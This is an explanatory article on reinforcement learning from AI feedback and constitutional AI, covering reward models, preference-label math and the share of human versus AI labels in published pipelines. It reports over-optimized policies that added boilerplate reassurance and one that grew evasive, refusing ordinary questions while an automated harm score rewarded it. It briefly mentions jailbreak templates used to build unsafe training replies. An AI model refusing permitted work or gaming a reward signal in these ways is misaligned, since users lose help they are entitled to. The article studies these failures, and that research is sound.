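# Human preference data as a check on AI feedback in RLAIF and constitution-based training

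## How AI judges replace human raters, and what human labels are still for

Developers train conversational language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text that people wrote. It then learns to respond to requests by training on sample answers. In a later stage, a rater compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the rating, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does some or all of it.

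*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with a regularly updated web edition, calls RLAIF a default method in the field. Price is a large part of the reason. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one piece of AI feedback costs under a cent. Lambert also writes that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, and that companies still regard their human data as a major technical advantage.

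### From a human label to a changed model

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on the responses of 21 language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The human rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

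The label is a single bit that records which answer won, but not why. The rater may have chosen the winning answer because it was correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018, but it was also longer and more cautious. Only many pairs together can separate the effects of those qualities. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later RLHF, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired 40 contractors and had them rank model outputs for about 33,000 training prompts.

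These labels train a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, r, for a prompt and response. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will pick Ramaphosa 82 times in 100. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose Ramaphosa, this loss is 0.20. If the rater chose Zuma, it is 1.70, and training adjusts the scores much more, moving them toward each other. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give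 the same prediction.

The last step updates the policy, the language model being trained. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. So even in RLHF, a model provides the reward during the final stage. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Constitutional AI* when they introduce their own method, developed at the AI company Anthropic.

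A policy that chases the score alone can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref a frozen reference model, normally the policy before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives our two answers equally often, a reward gap of 1.5 with β = 1 makes the odds of the Ramaphosa answer about 4.5 to 1 under the best policy. With β = 0.5 the odds are 20 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they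 exceed three million to 1. Errors in the reward are amplified in the same way, so at β = 0.1 an undeserved 0.2 points multiplies a response's odds by about 7. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution but move toward it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives from this solution a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO writes the reward as β log(π/π_ref), substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the policy on the preference pairs with a single classification loss.

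### Putting a model in the rater's place

In the notation of Liu and colleagues, RLAIF replaces the human probability of preferring one response with an AI judge's probability. The remaining steps can stay the same because they don't depend on who made the label. The judge is a language model with a prompt. Bai and colleagues show it a conversation, two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, called the constitution. One principle is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two letters become the label.

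In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave the judge rating instructions like those human annotators receive, instead of a constitution. In their best prompt for summaries, the judge wrote out its reasoning before picking "1" or "2". They ran each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and averaged the results because judges tend to favor a response based on its position.

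One of their examples is a post by someone who wanted an adoption fee back because their new kittens had a parasite. Summary 1 mentioned the agency's disclaimer and a diagnosis of Giardia, while Summary 2 was only two sentences long. At the most deterministic setting, the judge chose Summary 1 and called it accurate. With more random sampling, the judge chose Summary 2 and credited it with the Giardia diagnosis, which appears only in Summary 1. Lee and colleagues describe the Giardia detail as a hallucination, so neither rationale is sound.

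Judgments like these can train the policy in two ways. In standard RLAIF, the judge labels a fixed set of pairs and a reward model learns to reproduce the labels. The labels are usually soft, such as 0.6 to 0.4, so they preserve some of the judge's uncertainty. Lee and colleagues describe this as a form of distillation, which means training one model to copy another.

The other form, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. A judge that puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8 yields 7.1, or about 0.36 after rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. A reward model learns from responses the policy wrote before training, so it becomes outdated as the policy changes. Direct RLAIF avoids this problem because the judge itself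 rates the policy's current responses. When Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries using the same small judge, human raters preferred the directly scored policy 60% of the time. Rubrics, which Lambert traces to 2024 and 2025, extend direct scoring by having the judge score each response against a checklist written for that prompt, with items such as whether the answer names exactly five artifacts.

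A reward model can be trained on both human and AI preference pairs. Direct scoring has no such training set, so human preferences have to enter through the judge's prompt, the judge's own training, or a separate term in the reward.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data as "low-noise and high-bias". The Bradley–Terry formula illustrates the difference. If 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, the formula gives that answer a reward 0.41 higher than the other's. If careless raters flip one label in ten at random, the share falls to 58% and the gap to 0.32. The shorter answer still ranks higher, and more labels make the estimate more precise. But if a judge favors length and picks the shorter answer only 40% of the time, the longer answer's reward is 0.41 higher, and more labels from that judge won't correct this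 systematic bias. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's biases can pass into its labels and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them.

### Three jobs for human labels

The human labels that tie a pipeline to people's judgments are its human anchor. They can be used for training, correction or testing, so when a developer reports that a system "uses human feedback", it can be unclear which use is meant.

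People supplied all the preference labels used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness but used an AI judge to label harmlessness, then trained one reward model on both sets of labels.

Correction data are human labels used to adjust the AI judge's labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers n response pairs with human labels and a larger number, N, with AI labels. The judge is biased wherever its probability of preferring a response differs from the human probability. The human set can be far too small to train a good policy by itself but large enough to estimate the direction of the judge's bias.

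Researchers use human labels kept out of training to test whether the judge, the reward model or the finished policy matches what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues held out people as well as prompts. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced it. This experiment was preliminary, and they state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

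A pipeline can drop human labels for one of these jobs and keep them for another. In their main RLAIF runs, Lee and colleagues removed human labels from reward-model training but kept people for the final test, with about 2,000 rating tasks and three raters on each. Those raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for RLHF, and split evenly when they compared the two directly. The well-known finding that AI feedback can match human feedback therefore rests on human ratings. Lee and colleagues also used human labels to choose the judge's prompt. They tried up to eleven prompts for each task, scored them against human preferences, and used the best one. This is a light form of correction, and the labels used to pick the prompt can no longer provide a fully independent test of it.

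Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) reduce the human role further in *Human or Synthetic?*. In the synthetic arm of their experiment, one model writes both the user's messages and the candidate responses, a second model (Qwen-3-32B) labels the pairs, and a third (gpt-oss-20b) scores the trained policy against reference responses that human raters had chosen earlier. To check the scoring model, two of the authors each labeled 50 comparisons per task. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for one human-labeled example, those 200 labels would cost about $260. The same $1.30 buys well over a hundred synthetic helpfulness pairs. Testing needs far fewer labels than training, which helps explain why humans still label data for testing when budgets shrink. But with only 50 comparisons, a measured rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The check also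 covered only the model that scored the results, not the one that labeled the training pairs.

### Human input without human labels

A pipeline with no human labels still contains a good deal of human input. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in their constitution and wrote the worked examples that show the judge how to apply a principle. They say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

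A wider public could write or approve the principles, but its approval would need checking too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. It also argues that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might win different levels of support, although they amount to the same demand. The paper proposes testing such approval with pairs like this one.

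Pretraining text is another source, since the judge's sense of what a wise and polite person would say comes largely from what people have written. Rafailov and colleagues point out that those writers had varied goals, priorities and skills, and that the text includes their common misconceptions.

Many judges have also been through RLHF, so older human labels indirectly influence their judgments. The extent of this influence varies. Bai and colleagues mostly used a judge with only pretraining, but switched to one trained on human helpfulness labels when they wanted written reasoning. Lee and colleagues used judges that had been trained to follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning.

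All of this input was fixed before the policy wrote its first response. Even if the constitution is sensible, the judge can misapply it to a kind of answer that nobody foresaw. A person who reads that answer can disagree with the judge, which provides a check that the written constitution can't.

### If the judge departs from people

The usual signs of a healthy training run don't reveal a bias in the AI judge. For example, if the judge slightly but consistently prefers long answers, the reward model learns that preference and predicts the judge's labels well. The policy then writes longer answers, and its reward rises. Its evaluation score also rises if the finished policy is scored by the same judge or another with the same preference.

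Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes from an AI judge on every training pair, shuffling the order of the responses. On average, about 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority. They note that such consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences. A judge that always favored longer responses would also be consistent.

If a pipeline runs mainly on AI labels, whether developers can tell that its judge has departed from what people prefer depends on which human labels they still collect, how many, and for which responses, and on whether anyone compares those labels with the judge's.

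## Constitutional AI in 2022: which labels stayed human

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used an AI judge to label harmlessness, but people still labeled helpfulness and evaluated the finished models. The published counts are detailed enough to trace where human labels remained.

Earlier in 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two candidate replies at each turn. They picked the better reply when labeling for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they "red-teamed" the model, meaning they tried to provoke harmful behavior, and picked the more harmful reply. The resulting assistant often met sensitive questions with stock phrases like "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers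 rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. With a constitution, the researchers could ask for replies that engage with the request and explain the objection, without collecting new labels.

The human labels were also a less reliable standard than their number suggests. In the earlier paper, Bai and colleagues let workers define "helpful" and "harmful" themselves, and chose workers for the quality of their writing rather than for their agreement with other people's labels. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. When Anthropic researchers labeled about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

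### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The first stage of constitutional AI starts from a model Anthropic had trained with RLHF on helpfulness labels alone, so it usually complied with harmful requests. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The pipeline then instructs the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the model writes a critique that mentions the invasion of privacy. When instructed to rewrite the reply, the model advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The training data pairs the user's question with the rewritten reply and leaves out the critique, so the policy learns to give the better answer immediately.

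Each principle pairs a critique instruction with a matching rewrite instruction. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of the four rounds per prompt. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a language model generated another 140,335. To preserve helpfulness, they also sampled two replies from the helpful model for each of 135,296 human-written requests. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on roughly 731,000 revisions and 271,000 helpful replies.

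The critiques were often inaccurate. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision already refuses and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this reply as perfect, the third recommends a stronger condemnation, and the fourth objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. Each new principle prompts the model to find a fault, whether or not one remains. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies, and for large models, writing a critique before revising made little difference.

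Bai and colleagues measured this improvement with reward models trained only on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers caution that such scores become less reliable at high values. They did not use the human harmlessness labels to train the new assistant, but they did use them to test it, through these reward models.

### One reward model, two kinds of labels

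In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each red-team prompt, and the AI judge chose between them under a principle drawn from another list of 16. This gave 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, one per prompt. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on the mixture. Humans made about 43% of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then ran as in ordinary RLHF, starting from the fine-tuned model.

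That 43% is an average across the two kinds of comparison. Humans labeled all of the helpfulness comparisons and none of the harmlessness ones. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both, but they wanted to show that the method works without human harmlessness labels. They already had about 44,000 human red-teaming comparisons in the earlier dataset, and they trained an ordinary RLHF assistant on human labels for both qualities for comparison. In the constitutional version, if the AI judge misapplied a principle to some kind of harmful request, the training set had no human harmlessness labels that could correct the reward.

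Human labels also affected training beyond that 43%. The model that wrote the critiques and revisions had learned from human helpfulness labels to follow instructions, so every revision depended on those labels. Bai and colleagues expected that extensive prompting of a pretrained model could replace these labels too, but left that for later work.

People wrote a much smaller share of the prompts. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues added 965,442 model-written prompts to their existing set, bringing the total to 1.28 million, of which people had written about 14%. In the final stage, the reward model therefore mostly scored replies to model-written prompts.

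### Soft labels and the 40–60% clamp

How much a comparison affects the reward depends on the form of its label. A hard label, unlike a soft one, records only the winner. If p is the judge's probability for reply A and Δ is the reward gap r(A) − r(B), the training loss on a soft label is:

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, or at a gap of log(p / (1 − p)). That gap is 2.2 for a label of 0.9 and 0.41 for a label of 0.6. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no target gap. For judges that answered directly, Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspect the judge's probabilities were already fairly accurate.

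When the judge reasons step by step, the probability it assigns to its answer reveals little about whether that answer is right. Its written reasoning has usually named the better reply before it gives its letter, so the probability of that letter is close to 1 and reflects how firmly the reasoning committed to that reply. To match a label of 0.999, a preference model must score the two replies 6.9 apart. Policies trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses.

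One remedy would be to sample the reasoning many times for each pair. If seven of ten samples favored reply A, the label would be 0.7. Bai and colleagues used less compute by clamping the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Limits of 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and 40% and 60% helped more. The clamp never changes which reply wins, but it caps the reward gap implied by a single pair's label at 0.41. This matters because reinforcement learning magnifies gaps. In the exact solution with β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies a reply's odds by about 58, while a gap of 2.2 multiplies them by more than three billion.

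A drawback of clamping is that a judge with good reason to be sure produces the same label as one barely past 60%. Clamping also gives the judge's labels less weight relative to the human helpfulness labels, which were hard ones. While the reward model still scores both replies equally, the gradient on the score gap has a size of 0.5 for a hard label and 0.1 for a clamped one. By this arithmetic, the human comparisons supplied about 79% of the total gradient at the start of training, although they were only 43% of the comparisons. That share changes as the scores move apart, but a count of labels is clearly a rough guide to whose judgments shape the reward.

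### Testing the judge

Bai and colleagues first checked whether language models could recognize the better of two replies. They used 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. Of these, 221 came from earlier work, and models already scored well over 90% on them. The other 217 were harder and mostly concerned subtle harms. In some, the right answer was a harmless and helpful reply and the wrong answer was an evasive one.

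The AI judges treated each pair as a multiple-choice question. For comparison, reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels were marked correct when they scored the better reply higher. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger judges considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the best judges were approaching the accuracy of the human-trained reward model. Bai and colleagues inferred from the trend that larger judges would be competitive with that model. The test had 438 questions, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about three points either way, and small differences between judges mean little.

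A human-trained reward model is also a fallible benchmark. The reward model in the earlier paper by Bai and colleagues was right on 86% of the original 221 pairs, and its three most confident errors all concerned honesty. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply is a fluent explanation with wrong figures, including a threshold of 250 electoral votes instead of 270. The reward model scored the fluent explanation much higher. An AI judge could match this reward model's accuracy and still share its bias toward confident prose.

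In a second test, Bai and colleagues asked models whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in 254 red-team conversations, and checked their answers against the crowdworkers' own ratings. Accuracy improved with model size and with step-by-step reasoning. But the test contained no borderline cases, because the researchers kept only conversations that both the crowdworker and an independent reviewer placed at the very top or very bottom of the harm scale.

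A calibration plot for the 438 questions compares the judge's stated probabilities with how often its answers were right. A well-calibrated judge is right four times in five when it gives a probability of 80%. The 52-billion-parameter judge came reasonably close, which supports the use of soft labels. The support is indirect because researchers had written the test pairs so that one reply was better, whereas both replies in a training pair came from the same model and could be nearly alike. A judge that is well calibrated on the test pairs could still be overconfident on the training pairs.

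### Crowdworkers compare the finished models

The main evidence about the finished assistants came from crowdworkers, who wrote messages to two models at a time and picked the reply that was more helpful or less harmful. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 model snapshots from different points in training. Since each comparison involves two models, a snapshot took part in about 860 helpfulness and 680 harmlessness comparisons on average. The conversations resembled the training data but did not overlap with it.

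"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" converts its comparison results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A model that leads another by D points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of them.

After the first stage, the constitutional model was less harmful than the helpful-only RLHF model but more harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than both, with little loss of helpfulness. The version whose judge reasoned step by step was slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful than the version whose judge did not. Part of the lead over the RLHF assistant may be due to new instructions that told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

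The tests used about 18,400 human comparisons, one for every seven used in training. These were the only direct human check on whether the AI harmlessness labels had worked. Anthropic wrote in an April 2023 policy summary of the work by Bai and colleagues that the method "partly replaces" RLHF but is no substitute for robust testing before deployment.

### Harsh replies and boilerplate

Reinforcement learning against the mixed reward model could also go on too long, an example of the general problem of over-optimizing an imperfect reward. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models could be too harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, and could add the same comforting language to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model firmly rejected the idea and explained why racism is unjust, then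 assured the user of their own worth and offered to listen.

A reassuring sentence like that is fine in a single reply. Under several principles, the judge had to choose the more thoughtful, friendly or polite response, and a judge that looks at one pair at a time could reasonably favor the reassuring reply every time. The problem only becomes obvious to someone who reads many replies and sees the same phrase in all of them, and a pairwise label can't record that a phrase is overused. Bai and colleagues give sample replies as evidence but don't measure how often the phrase appears.

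The researchers responded partly by editing the constitution. For example, they revised one principle to steer the judge away from replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Drawing from 16 principles instead of one also helped, as did the soft and clamped labels. They assessed most of these improvements by eye. In this case, they checked the judge by reading transcripts and rewriting its instructions, without collecting new preference labels.

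### Removing the human comparisons

A year later, Anthropic researchers trained a policy against a reward model that used no human comparisons. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one broad idea, "do what's best for humanity", could replace a detailed list of rules. They wrote nine versions of it, and an AI judge applied them to 97,706 pairs of replies to questions that probed traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They then trained three 175-billion-parameter policies, each against a different reward model.

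| Reward model | AI comparisons | Human helpfulness comparisons | What crowdworkers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principle only | 97,706 | 0 | Helpfulness fell steadily, and harmlessness fell late in training |
| General principle plus helpfulness | 97,706 | 97,706 | About as helpful as regular constitutional AI, and nearly as harmless |
| Regular constitutional AI | 97,706 | 97,706 | The reference for the other two |

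All three policies started from the same model and trained for 500 steps on the same prompts, half of which were ordinary requests for help.

The policy trained without human comparisons performed best around step 250, when crowdworkers found it as harmless as regular constitutional AI. After that, its answers became evasive. Kundu and colleagues tracked its answers when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power. The answer was immortality at the start and after 100 steps. After 250 steps, the policy declined to choose and described itself as simply a digital assistant. By step 500, its answer advised the user to turn to friends, family or mental health professionals and offered a list of counseling resources. The policy whose reward model included human helpfulness comparisons avoided this decline.

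An automated harm score gave the opposite result. Kundu and colleagues took a model that predicts how people would rate a red-team attack, from 0 for no harm to 4 for high harm, and applied it to replies to 64 held-out prompts. By this measure, the policy trained on AI feedback alone was the least harmful of the three, and it kept improving throughout training. An evasive model scores well because refusals do no harm. The scoring model had learned from human ratings of harm only, while crowdworkers who talked with the policy could also notice that it had stopped being useful. The automated score alone would have given a developer no reason to stop at step 250.

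The experiment is good evidence that human comparisons can help both in the reward model and in testing. Helpfulness stayed stable when the reward model included them, and in testing they exposed a failure that an automated score had rewarded. The experiment doesn't show that the helpfulness labels had to come from people. The reward model for the evasive policy contained no helpfulness comparisons from any source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who gave the labels from the effect of what they were about. To do that, Kundu and colleagues would have needed a fourth reward model with 97,706 helpfulness comparisons labeled by an AI judge. Lee and colleagues found that AI labels did about as well as human labels for summaries, so AI helpfulness labels might have prevented much of the decline.

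Other differences complicate the comparison. The mixed reward model was trained on twice as many comparisons, and Kundu and colleagues converted its AI labels to hard labels to match the human data. The reward model without human data was trained only on replies to questions about AI traits, yet half the replies it scored during reinforcement learning were to everyday requests. Kundu and colleagues offer the lack of helpfulness data as a hypothesized explanation, and they trained one policy per reward model.

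All three policies, including the first, began from a model that had already been through 250 steps of RLHF on human helpfulness labels. The experiment therefore shows what happened when human comparisons stopped partway through, after the model had already learned from them to be helpful. It doesn't show how a policy would perform without that start, and the decline could have come sooner.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, removed human preference labels at a much smaller scale, using Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. After a round of critiques and revisions, GPT-4o labeled about 5,000 training pairs for harmlessness, and Zhang trained the model on them with DPO. The success rate of attacks on the model fell from 71% to 42%. Its average score on a two-turn conversation benchmark also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn.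 At the end of some replies, the model got stuck repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day.

Zhang did not run a comparison with human helpfulness labels, so the lower scores don't show whether such labels would have helped. Zhang traced the repeated endings to the first-stage revisions, which contained strings of emojis that the model learned to imitate. Better preference labels would have come too late to keep those strings out of the training data, but a person who read a sample of the revisions could have caught them. Zhang suggests having another AI model clean up the data.

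In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023, when it first trained its Claude models with constitutional AI. Claude now uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how many human comparisons it still uses alongside this data.

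## How much of the preference signal is still human in recent pipelines

Other developers also leave out that number, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Developers of open models publish more. In their pipelines published since late 2024, the human share of preference labels ranges from zero to about 61%, which doesn't show a steady decline from the 43% in constitutional AI.

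### Counts from open pipelines

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases training data along with its models, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the preference pairs for its 2024 model family Tülu 3. To choose a judge, Ai2 had several AI models label responses to the same 10,000 prompts, then trained a policy on each set of labels. It did not include human raters in the comparison. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B led to similar benchmark scores, so Ai2 chose GPT-4o based on ease of use, cost and speed. The resulting dataset had about 271,000 pairs, based on figures in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which removed some 6,000 duplicate prompts and kept 264,806 pairs.

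A year later, Ai2 built a preference set without any judge. For the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, it had two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, answer each of 200,000 prompts. The larger model's answer always counted as the better one. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further training the model to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, while training it on the contrast between the two answers helped. In the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 57.6% to 62.7% at this stage, though a score for following precise instructions fell from 77.9 to 75.9.

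Ai2 used these pairs to improve reasoning, whereas earlier developers had used preference pairs mainly to match what people like. But always preferring the larger model's response also rewards that model's habits. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* inspects similar pairs from two smaller Qwen models and finds some in which only the larger model was correct and others in which it simply gave more detail. Ai2's set contains no human labels that would show whether readers wanted the extra detail.

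NVIDIA has kept using human labels to train its Nemotron models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, of which about 50,000 (61%) came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets that NVIDIA had paid people to annotate. Some of the remaining pairs reverse Ai2's rule by matching a bad answer from a stronger model with a good answer from a weaker one. NVIDIA got the bad answers by, for instance, giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. The researchers write that the answers in each pair would otherwise have been too easy for the reward model to tell apart.

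For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used a generative reward model, meaning a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring two responses. NVIDIA started from a large Qwen3 model and used reinforcement learning to bring its scores closer to the labels. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). With the constants given in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the judge's own reward is:

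−10·F − |s₁ − h₁| − |s₂ − h₂| − |q − g|

F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The judge's scores are s₁ and s₂ and its ranking is q; the corresponding values in the data are h₁, h₂ and g. For example, if annotators gave two responses scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, a judge that outputs scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 gets −2. A perfect match gets 0.

The labels came from HelpSteer3 and from Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' responses. NVIDIA added safety pairs that no human had rated. For a harmful request, it paired a safe reply with an unsafe one, which it obtained with jailbreak templates or by prompting a model directly. For a harmless request, it paired a normal answer with a needless refusal. Much as in 2022, people judged general helpfulness and an automated process supplied the safety labels.

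Later Nemotron models also use new preference data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists "more recently collected human preference data" alongside HelpSteer3 and the Arena votes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions newly collected preference data but does not specify who labeled it.

| Pipeline | Human preference labels in training | Preference labels without a human rater | Source of the label or reward | How developers tested the judge or policy |
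|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | None in the synthetic pipeline | About 271,000 | GPT-4o, trained by OpenAI | Benchmark scores of policies trained on each judge's labels |
| *Olmo 3* (Think) | None | 200,000 | A fixed rule that the larger model wins | Automated benchmarks, plus informal reading by staff |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | About 50,000 | Up to 32,000 | Reward model trained by NVIDIA | Not given with the label counts |
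| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | About 40,000 from HelpSteer3, plus part of a set of 140,000 Arena votes | Safety pairs, count not given | Qwen3 model, trained further by NVIDIA | Two public judge benchmarks and an internal set; GPT-4.1 scored chat quality |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Count not given | Count not given | Judge trained by NVIDIA | Internal chat benchmark |

The last column contains nothing like the 18,400 fresh human comparisons with which Bai and colleagues tested their finished assistants.

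### Why one percentage misleads

The human share of the preference signal depends heavily on the stage of training. Each step of Nemotron 3 Nano's reinforcement learning used 128 prompts with 16 responses each. Comparing every pair of responses would take 120 judgments per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a ring and compared each with the next. This took 16 judgments per prompt and 2,048 per step, all made by a judge model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that HelpSteer3 has 36,299 human training comparisons, excluding ties. The judge model exceeds that number in 18 steps, and it would have exceeded the human total within 90 even if NVIDIA had also used all 140,000 Arena votes. As in the final stage of ordinary RLHF, people supplied none of the judgments during this stage.

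A run with a human share of zero can still depend on human labels through its judge. If another company trained that judge on 300,000 human comparisons, the run's own count would include none of them. Similarly, NVIDIA used a Nemotron judge to pick the best of several candidate chat responses for the fine-tuning data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Those choices wouldn't count as human labels, or even as preference data.

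Adding up label counts across models overstates the amount of human data, because developers reuse labels. NVIDIA used HelpSteer3 to help train the judges for Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron 3 Super and both Cascade models, the second of which is described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). If HelpSteer3's annotators shared a preference for long bulleted answers, for example, all four judges could have learned it.

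The labels also differ. HelpSteer3's come from professional annotators who wrote reasons for their choices, while Arena's come from site visitors. The roughly 109,000 pairs behind the judge in *RightDiff* (2026) include about 80,000 from the Chinese developer Skywork, whose sources passed through automatic rules and human verification. People checked existing data there, which is a smaller human contribution than labeling each pair from scratch. Other pairs contrast working code with a copy in which a person or program deliberately inserted a bug, so the label reflects fact rather than taste.

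The difficulty of the comparisons matters as well. For its reinforcement learning stage, *RightDiff* keeps only 5,000 comparisons, all of which the partly trained judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. A judge learns little from a pair it already gets right every time, but that pair adds as much to the number of comparisons as a hard one.

Preferences of any kind are now only part of the reward. Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from several specialized teacher models, and only the chat teacher trained mainly on preferences. The others learned from rewards such as whether code passed its tests or an answer matched a reference. In the stage that combined the teachers, NVIDIA sent the chat teacher 20% of about 15,000 prompts, then 30% of about 41,000, or roughly 27% overall. The human part of the training signal can therefore shrink even if humans still provide the same share of preference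 labels.

### Training on the constitution itself

Much of Anthropic's recent alignment data doesn't consist of comparisons. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, described as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. They list several Claude models as authors, so even the principles are no longer entirely human.

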